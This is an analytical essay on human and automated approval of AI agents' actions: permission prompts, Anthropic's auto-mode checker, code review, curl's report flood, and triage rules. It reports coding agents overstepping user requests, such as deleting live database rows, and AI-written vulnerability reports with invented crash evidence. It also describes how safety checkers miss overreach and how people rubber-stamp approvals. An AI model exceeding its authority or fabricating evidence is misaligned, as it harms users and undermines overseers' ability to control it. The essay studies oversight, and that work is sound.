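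Since both options were reasonable, following the agent was not a false approval. But the agent largely determined the outcome even though the analysts examined these decisions. The definition of a false approval assumes that an approver would reach a verdict of their own after full examination, and that verdict is less stable when the proposer also guides the examination. The agent had a weaker effect on the analysts' final recommendation. According to Mediafax, 54% recommended expanding the programme they were studying to everyone when the agent favoured that, and 36% when it didn't.

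### One dangerous command

Anthropic's August article also reports a direct test of how often people catch a dangerous request. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

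The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic checker, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The checker blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the checker allowed. These counts imply the full breakdown:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
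|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the checker to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the checker alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they caught few of the commands that the checker missed.

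The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate stayed the same.

For these testers, *m*, the share of bad proposals that get through, was about 0.86. Suppose Claude Code's users are equally likely to miss a dangerous command, and one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. Among 10,000 prompts, ten would be dangerous, and users would approve about nine of them. At a 3% refusal rate, users would refuse 300 prompts in all, but only one or two of those would be dangerous. The refusal rate is therefore almost no evidence of whether users would notice a serious threat.

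### Tired testers or sensible ones

The testers' misses fit the accept-or-refuse model's prediction for when bad proposals are rare. The testers seem to have paid little attention. If they approved 97% of all prompts, as Claude Code's users do, then letting through 83% of dangerous commands early in a session means they behaved as though approving one would do them only 1.9λ of harm, where λ is the burden of one unit of attention. After 50 prompts, when they let through 95%, the figure was 0.5λ.

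If fatigue explains this change, λ rose, and reading a command came to take about three and a half times as much effort as it did at the start. But testers could also have become more confident that the prompts were harmless, with no change in λ. A rise in their overall approval rate from 97% to 99.2% would be enough to account for the whole decline. Someone who has just seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another, so even a fully alert tester might have read less closely as the session went on.

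Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands when they had seen few prompts. Even if fatigue caused the entire later decline in the catch rate, eliminating it would only bring the rate back to about 17%.

Low stakes could explain much of the rest. Testers had no projects of their own to lose, so a rationally inattentive tester had little reason to read anything. Habit may also have played a part, especially for anyone who approves similar prompts at work. Some testers may have read the command without understanding it, or understood it and assumed that a test environment would contain the damage.

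The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave a similar mix of reasons. The study concluded that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than greater trust in the agent. This is a problem for any tool that learns from past approvals which actions to allow in future, because it would treat approvals given out of habit or fatigue as considered preferences.

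A few changes to the experiment could separate these causes. If half the testers took a break after 50 prompts and then caught more dangerous commands than the others, fatigue would be the likely cause, because a break doesn't change what they have learned about the prompts. Paying testers for each dangerous command they stopped would show whether they had been saving effort. Unless the vendor chose the position of the planted command at random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

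### How far the result carries

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and wanted to show that its checker could safely replace the prompts. It also chose the test commands and decided which ones counted as dangerous. If the checker's rules define danger in much the same way, the test would favour the checker, even if nobody intended this.

The artificial setting could bias the result in either direction. Programmers working on their own code have more to lose than the testers did, so they might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and programmers at work have deadlines and other distractions. Real dangers may also be harder to spot than a planted command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. They are probably rarer than one per session, and people in the visual-search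 experiments missed more targets when targets were rare.

The 13.6% also measures how people perform with a particular kind of prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, proposes two hypotheses for later research. The first is that developers would review requests more closely and make better decisions if prompts previewed an action's effects. The second is that they review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. Anthropic's result supports the second hypothesis, but its study had no group that saw better prompts, so it compares an automatic checker with human review of the least informative prompts.

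Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that the form of the prompt matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents in which AI agents mishandled files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. Since people report incidents only when something goes wrong, these counts can't show how often either kind of approval causes harm.

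Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies tell users to check what an agent does but don't give them the means to do so, and that prolonged use of these systems wears down the skills that checking requires. They want agents to slow users down at important moments and help them keep track of the work, and employers to rotate reviewers and train them to notice fatigue. If they are right, the low catch rate is partly the product's fault. But their argument draws on earlier research into automation, and the paper doesn't test whether these changes would bring the catch rate close to 89%.

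### Users who switch the prompts off

Many users no longer answer every prompt individually. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Almost all of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

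At some point, 62% of users had also turned off permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Experience seems to make people more willing to do this. In Anthropic's earlier usage study, new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong, instead of approving each step in advance.

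These settings change the default from refusal to acceptance. The 97% figure understates how much is accepted, because it counts only the prompts that users still see.

Whether turning prompts off makes sense depends on what the agent can reach. Suppose that one command in 5,000 is dangerous, that reading a prompt takes ten seconds and that an hour of the programmer's time is worth $90. Reading all 5,000 prompts would take about 14 hours and cost $1,250. If the worst the agent can do is spoil a copy of some files, reading them all wastes money. If it can delete a company's customer database, $1,250 is a very low price for preventing that. The programmer may not think so, because the company would bear most of the loss.

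How often an agent proposes something dangerous also depends on its maker's instructions. Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* summarises a study of about 7,500 runs of four coding agents. Three of them, including Claude Code and Codex, did more than the user had asked in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which relies on asking permission to continue. In a comparison using Claude Code, removing one sentence that told it to get the user's consent raised the rate from 0% to 17.1%. These figures are third-hand. They also count whole runs, each of which may contain many commands, so the share of commands that go beyond the request will usually be lower.

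### The automatic checker

Anthropic offers a setting called auto mode that replaces most prompts. Actions that only read or search files run immediately, and so do actions covered by a user's narrower rules. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because programmers can review and reverse them later. Everything else goes to the checker, including commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode ignores users' broadest permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python program, because they would let the riskiest actions skip the checker.

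The checker compares each action with what the user asked for, using the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and the checker examines in more detail only the actions it flags. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as deleting stored data in bulk, sending private data to outside services or weakening security settings. A vague request doesn't count as permission for a drastic step, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

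In March, Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first pass | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass removes almost all the unnecessary interruptions but misses more of the real problems. The miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the checker is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

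The company later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, to find the checker's weaknesses. Changes made during that work cut its miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that in independent tests using a benchmark called AmPermBench, automated permission systems also missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

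### When the checker hands back control

When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running unattended, the program stops. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026).

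A prompt about a blocked action deserves much more attention than an ordinary one. If one action in a thousand oversteps, and the checker makes errors at the rates measured in March, about one blocked action in six would be a real problem. In the accept-or-refuse model, that higher base rate makes prompts worth reading again, so a few prompts about blocked actions should get far better scrutiny than hundreds about routine ones.

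Mitchell and colleagues' argument suggests a weakness in this arrangement. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. A user who has left an agent working for hours may return to find three blocked commands and have little idea what led to them, even though these are the decisions where the user's judgment matters most.

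Some users keep the riskiest decisions for themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each action by hand. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro does the same before the agent's reviews go out to colleagues. Before auto mode existed, he built his own checker, which approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their examples don't show how common such care is. They are closer to the rationally inattentive approver than the testers were, since they focus their attention where mistakes would do serious harm.

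### Sessions that went wrong

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to data analysis. An AI model scored each session for how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious damage that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

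This evidence comes from people's own projects, unlike the study with paid testers, but the comparison is less direct. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends reviewing actions by hand before major changes to live systems. If people follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work where mistakes are serious, and will look worse even if users review them well. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm and would bias the comparison against auto mode.

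The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Auto mode would have the lower rate across all sessions only if Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

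### Automatic approval becomes the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the checker as a research preview for customers on its Team plan and recommended using it only in isolated environments. In early June the company extended it to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026*, 2026). On August 14 auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users had already chosen another setting. An update on October 22 said auto mode would become the default in most of Anthropic's other Claude apps on those plans the following week.

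By early November, recent versions of Claude Code defaulted to auto mode on every plan when someone used them interactively in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Users and their employers could still choose manual approval. OpenAI's Codex has a similar setting called Auto-review.

Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At business customers that adopted auto mode, its users also submit about 25% more sets of code changes, which moves some of the burden of approval to whoever reviews the finished code. Enthusiastic users may have adopted auto mode first, so it may not have caused all of the increase.

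Anthropic has also tightened some of the remaining prompts. Since October 30, users reviewing recently blocked actions can approve one only if they can read it in full on the screen. A setting added on November 6 automatically refuses any action that would otherwise wait for the user's permission and lets the agent carry on without it.

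## Reviewing code that AI wrote

Most software teams don't let one programmer change a shared product alone. They use *code review*, in which the programmer bundles the changes into a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it, comments, asks for corrections and decides whether to approve it. Someone then *merges* the approved request into the product. Code review catches faults and keeps more than one person familiar with each part of the code. An unapproved request isn't supposed to join the product, so the formal default is refusal. But a reviewer can approve a request with a click, much as a user approves an agent's command.

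### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of coding tools.

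The company reached that point in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

Reviewing grew much more slowly than writing. The company's total volume of requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load doubled. What reviewers did with each request also changed:

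| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Requests that an AI reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |
| Requests merged | 91% | 85% |

These shares imply that about 11 of every 100 requests in early 2025 had no human reviewer. For every 100 requests in that period, there would have been 310 in the same period of 2026, and the number without a human reviewer would have risen ninefold to about 99. The number with a written comment would have risen only from 39 to about 65.

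The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this pattern if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say, and an AI reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. But reviewers with twice the load probably didn't read every request as closely as before.

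Reviewers who did look at AI-written pull requests didn't rush them. A study by He and colleagues compared them with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and drew about 9% more human comments.

The company kept its review queue from growing mainly by sending less work through it. Among requests that a person commented on, one in ten took more than about 114 hours from start to finish at the worst point. That figure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Across all requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, because a growing share went through without a person commenting. Late in the period, the company began sending some requests through AI review and automatic approval, so accepting code that no person had read became partly official.

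### Did quality hold?

There were few *reverts*, which are requests that undo an earlier one, and their share of requests fell slightly. This may mean that the code was as good as before because AI reviewers and better tools made up for the missing human attention, or that people looked less closely and the faults haven't surfaced yet.

A rough calculation shows why the revert rate can't settle the matter. Suppose 5% of requests arrive with a serious fault, reviewers who write comments catch half of these faults, reviewers who approve silently catch a tenth, and the rest get through. Given the company's shares of commented and silent reviews, 3.8% of requests would have gone through with a fault before the surge and 4.2% after it. That rise would be hard to see in monthly reverts, but the number of faults getting through would have grown about 3.5-fold because of the extra volume.

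Suppose AI reviewers catch a third of the faults that people miss. The share of faulty requests would then fall from about 3.5% to 3.1%, but the number of faults would still grow 2.7-fold. These catch rates are invented, and the AI reviewer's may be too high, because a reviewer built on a similar model may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code. Either way, the revert rate could stay steady while many more faults enter the product.

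A count of reverts also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed and faults that developers repair without undoing the original change, which is easier now that an agent can draft the fix. He and colleagues estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many requests of all kinds. They couldn't tell whether the extra requests fixed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. Part of the rise may come from labelling, because the researchers sorted requests by title and AI tools write more uniform titles.

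In their most direct test, the researchers checked whether developers had to repair their own AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within seven days of merging, these developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the shared store for a project's code), but also more likely to open a new feature there. The two effects differed by 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points either way. This is reassuring about quick failures. However, the test doesn't cover faults that a colleague fixed or that took months to appear, and the share of AI-written requests had risen fastest in the last five months of the data.

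He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out some harm. That seems right for faults. The evidence that scrutiny fell is stronger, because people reviewed a smaller share of requests and commented on a smaller share. To learn how that affected the product, the company would have to trace outages and customer complaints back to the requests that caused them, or slip known faults into the queue and count how many of them the reviewers approve.

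### Other measurements in 2026

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the period, 17% of their pull requests showed traces of AI authorship. Throughout the period, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The median gap in review rates between these and the AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points.

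That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The study found the lowest review rates among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Reviewers looked at fewer than 30% of their requests, or about 40% counting only repositories active throughout. But the rate for this group was already about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so some of the neglect predates the agents. Fleet operators may be senior people whose colleagues had long let them merge their own work.

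Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell. If AI mainly lets more people produce as much as the most prolific do, the average request will get less review even if nobody treats AI-written code differently.

In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed all the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, usually because they ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the problem. Some found evidence of the defect but misread it.

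The tasks were short and participants faced no consequences for missing a defect, so the miss rate at work may differ. But the defects they missed are the kind that would not change a company's revert rate for months.

### What developers do instead of reading everything

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. They found that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. A common shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Another, which Mitchell and colleagues highlight from the same interviews, was to treat the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

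Both shortcuts save a lot of attention, because a plan or a list of test results takes a minute to read and the code may take an hour. But a test covers only what its writer thought of. If the agent misunderstood the task and then wrote both the code and the tests, the tests won't reveal the mistake. An approved plan helps only if the agent follows it, and it won't reveal a faulty line of code.

Besides reviewing the result, the developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it and watched it run. The person who ran the agent may therefore have scrutinized a request closely even if a colleague approves it without comment. But that person isn't an independent reviewer, and some developers in the same interviews felt distant from code they hadn't written and struggled to review it.

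Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI and found people adjusting their effort to the stakes. One said they wouldn't use the AI's output directly for a high-value task but accepted it more readily for a minor one. Another checked the system closely at first but stopped after it had done well for a while. Several skimmed summaries, and one described trying a few functions of a finished program and moving on without reading the code.

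Rational inattention predicts most of this, since people who vary their effort with the stakes aren't acting purely from habit. Some accounts don't fit, though. One participant said that when they were very busy they might not notice that they had stopped thinking, and another started checking again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Skimming may be sound for one minor task, but people who skim this way wouldn't notice if the tasks gradually became more important.

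Neither set of interviews can show how common these habits are. Dhanorkar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, sought out heavy users, and 12 of the 17 developers they interviewed also worked there. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed both students and professionals, and asked about writing and looking things up as well as programming.

### curl stops paying for reports

The company's reviewers judged requests from colleagues, but open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve, also receive proposals from strangers. One of the best documented is curl, a free program and code library for moving data over the internet, with billions of installations. A small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains it.

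Strangers propose changes to curl through pull requests and through vulnerability reports, which claim to have found a flaw an attacker could use and ask the team to confirm and fix it. The default for both is refusal, because nothing in curl changes until a maintainer acts.

For years curl paid a bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities through the platform HackerOne. AI then made it easy to produce a plausible report in minutes. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October 2026, describes one that cited a nonexistent function and invented the evidence of a crash. Maintainers had to spend time disproving each such report. Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, banned offenders and publicly shamed some, but people stopped admitting it, and anyone he banned could open a new account. On February 1, 2026, curl ended the bounty and left HackerOne.

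In the accept-or-refuse model, the share of bad reports had risen so far that reading reports was hardly worthwhile. Removing the money was a way to discourage the worst ones without refusing every report unread.

### Too many good reports

In April, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg said the worthless reports had stopped, mainly because the AI tools had improved, and that a growing number of very good ones had replaced them. curl had also returned to HackerOne, without the bounty. In a late May post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Stenberg said reports were arriving at a rate of more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

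Better reports don't reduce the work. A maintainer could often dismiss a fabricated report quickly, but according to Stenberg's slides, assessing a real one takes hours or days, although the fix is usually quick. For a stretch in October, curl received ten new reports a day. At four hours each, they would take 40 hours of work a day, enough to occupy five people full time.

In response, Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would accept no vulnerability reports, by email or any other route, from July 1 until August 3 so that the maintainers could rest. The pause applied regardless of a report's quality or its author's reputation.

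The curl team couldn't do this permanently. In *"ignore the slop"*, Stenberg (2026) replied to people who had told him to ignore anything written with AI's help. He said AI was involved in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months, and that these reports were typically accurate. Ignoring them would leave real flaws in users' software, and some maintainers sell curl support to customers who expect secure releases.

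Dismissing only the minor reports wouldn't work either. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that if curl refuses to list a genuine flaw in the public register of vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it. Since October 26 the project has instead asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, which hosts its code, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Only more serious flaws stay private, and over 90% of past submissions fell below that level of severity. The disadvantage is that attackers can read about the minor flaws before a fix is out.

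Pull requests are easier to refuse, because if a good one is never merged, users miss an improvement but aren't left with a known hole. Stenberg (2026) reported in his weekly email *Daniel's week* on October 24 that AI-assisted requests had risen steeply, and that he suspected some contributors didn't understand the code their agents had written. curl now lets each contributor have only two requests open at a time, whether or not they use AI. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-generated text.

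Maintainers of other projects describe the same load. Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic across servers, has also seen the same flaw reported several days in a row, according to Elektroniktidningen. Maintainers traditionally keep a new vulnerability secret until they have a fix, but Tarreau sees little point in secrecy when anyone with a common AI tool could find the same flaw the next day. He wrote that he and others were gradually giving up the practice.

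### Colleagues and strangers

The software company and curl both received far more proposals than their reviewers could study. The company's reviewers approved more with less reading, while curl capped, postponed or turned away what it couldn't read.

Trust in the sender explains much of the difference. A reviewer at a company knows the author, has usually seen their earlier work, and can expect them to fix whatever breaks. A maintainer may know nothing about a stranger except an account name that is easy to replace. In the accept-or-refuse model, trust is a low estimate of the sender's base rate of bad proposals. The break-even point in the earlier example was one bad proposal in 21, so an approver would accept unread work from a colleague whose proposals are bad 3% of the time and refuse it from a stranger whose proposals are bad 10% of the time. As volume grows, approvers have less attention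 for each proposal and rely more on the default that the sender's reputation already favoured.

The two cases differ in other ways, so trust can't be the whole explanation. The company had told its developers to merge more, while curl had no such target. The company can often undo a bad change the same day, but a bad change in curl spreads to devices that its maintainers can't reach. Curl also closed its channel in July, when the reports were better than ever, so under default refusal a shortage of time can shut out senders whose work the approver respects.

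*On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests that people had written with AI and found that most closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got these requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. When people wrote code without AI, these contributors waited longer than core members, as we would expect if reviewers trust core members more. Contributors who own little code aren't necessarily strangers, and they may send smaller or safer changes. Still, the result suggests that some projects accept unread work from people they barely know, and that curl's caution isn't universal.

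A good reputation doesn't guarantee acceptance either. In late October curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. On November 5 the service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the team assessed every report, even though it had invited them. It confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

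Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only 11% were the vulnerabilities they claimed to be, a lower rate than curl's average for the year. Part of the drop came about because the team had begun requiring more before calling something a vulnerability. As of November 18, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

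## Rules for choosing which proposals to examine

The software company left about a third of its pull requests without a human reviewer, and curl limited how many each contributor could have open. Both are triage rules, though rough ones. Approvers who can't read everything commonly use five kinds of rule, each of which works only under certain conditions:

| Rule | What the approver examines | What the rule needs |
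|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Proposals above a set value | Size that tracks possible harm, and a line that proposers can't easily get under |
| Risk score | Proposals rated most likely to be bad | A score that ranks proposals well, and a reviewer who reads what it flags |
| Random audit | A sample chosen by chance | Auditors who recognise a bad proposal, and a penalty that matters to the proposer |
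| Third-party alarm | Proposals that an outsider objects to | Outsiders who know about the proposal, lose enough to object and get a hearing |
| Limit or charge on volume | Most of a smaller pile | Proposers who can't cheaply return under another name |

Many approvers combine these rules. The SEC, for example, reviews risky companies more often but must review every company at least once every three years.

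### Size thresholds and American mergers

A size threshold takes almost no attention to apply, because the approver doesn't have to open the file. It also fits the accept-or-refuse model, in which a busy approver stops reading the smallest proposals first.

American merger law has used a size threshold since 1976. Companies planning a merger above a certain value must notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait 10 to 30 days before completing it. Smaller mergers need no notice, so although they are just as illegal if they harm competition, the agencies have to find out about them some other way. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that if small mergers seldom threaten competition, exempting them spares everyone expense and delay.

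In 2001, an amendment abruptly raised the threshold for reporting a merger from $15 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used the change to study how companies respond to an exemption. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes nearly all of the rise to companies reacting to weaker scrutiny. The old requirement had apparently deterred companies from proposing some mergers, a benefit that a count of blocked deals would have missed.

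An exemption can therefore worsen the pool of exempt proposals. In the earlier example, where a good proposal is worth +1 and a bad one −20, approving 100 unread proposals is a good policy if three are bad, because their total value is +37. If the exemption attracts two more bad proposals, the total falls to −3.

Wollmann's study doesn't show that the extra mergers did harm. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019), a critical commentary, notes that he acknowledged his data couldn't show this. Competitors also merge to save money, and some may have avoided notification because of the paperwork. The evidence that companies respond to the threshold is much stronger than the evidence that their response harmed consumers.

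The price of a company is also a poor measure of the harm a merger can do. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann studies kidney dialysis in the United States, an industry made up of many small local markets. Buying one clinic may cost a few million dollars, far below the current reporting threshold of about $134 million, and still leave a town with a single provider. A threshold based on local market share would track the harm more closely, but someone would have to work out the share for each deal, which would make the rule much harder to apply.

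### Risk scores and Swedish breast screening

Risk scores use more of what the approver can know about a proposal than just its size. The automatic checker in Claude Code is one example, and a large randomised trial tested another in breast screening.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening scan and act as the approvers. If they pass a woman's scan, she hears nothing more until her next appointment. A missed cancer is a false approval. Some missed cancers are later found as *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one.

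Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to a system in which software sorted the scans. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

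*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single reader. If the other 10% need two readings, 100 scans take 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives the measured cut in workload as 44.2%. The detection rates below also come from that review, and the other figures come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

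| | Sorted by AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the MASAI trial, the AI-sorted group had 12% fewer interval cancers, roughly 82 cases against 93, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that sorting didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded. AusDoc's headline presents the 12% fall as established, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, notes that it was not statistically significant.

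The rise in cancers found at screening is better established, but its meaning is less certain. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the sorted group, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The remaining extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the two years, or might never have caused illness. The European panel sees a benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. If the panel is right and the software mostly led to earlier diagnoses, women in the sorted group should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

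MASAI is good evidence for spending less attention on low-risk cases, but it doesn't show that an approver can skip them. A radiologist read every scan with the software's help, so the trial can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of that help. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD came closer to testing the software without readers. According to the systematic review, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a margin of error from 93% to 104%. A conference of radiologists still discussed the scans that the software flagged.

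Screening programmes also find out within a few years which cleared women had cancer, so they can check the score. A council that approves contracts, or a company that merges code, may never learn which of the proposals it rated low-risk were bad.

### Two AI systems with the same accuracy

The proposer can also supply the risk score. An AI system can state how confident it is in each piece of work, and the approver can read only the work it has low confidence in. Whether this saves any reading depends on how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

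In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this at the company Scale AI with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' medical records. One question asked whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers accepted confident verdicts automatically, assumed a clinician would review the rest, and looked for the least review needed to make the combined result 76% reliable.

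Without help, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach the target, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4 therefore needed 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases, despite its slightly higher accuracy without help.

Reviewing a case raises the chance of a correct decision on it by the reviewer's accuracy minus the system's accuracy on that case. Suppose a system is right 73% of the time and reviewers 95% of the time. If the system's confidence carries no information, each review adds 22 percentage points on average, and reviewing about 14% of cases raises overall reliability to 76%. If the system is right on only half of its least confident cases, reviewing one of those adds 45 points, and reviewing 7% of cases is enough to reach 76%. READY needs a larger share of cases reviewed, partly because it requires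 the lower end of a statistical margin, and not only the average, to meet the target.

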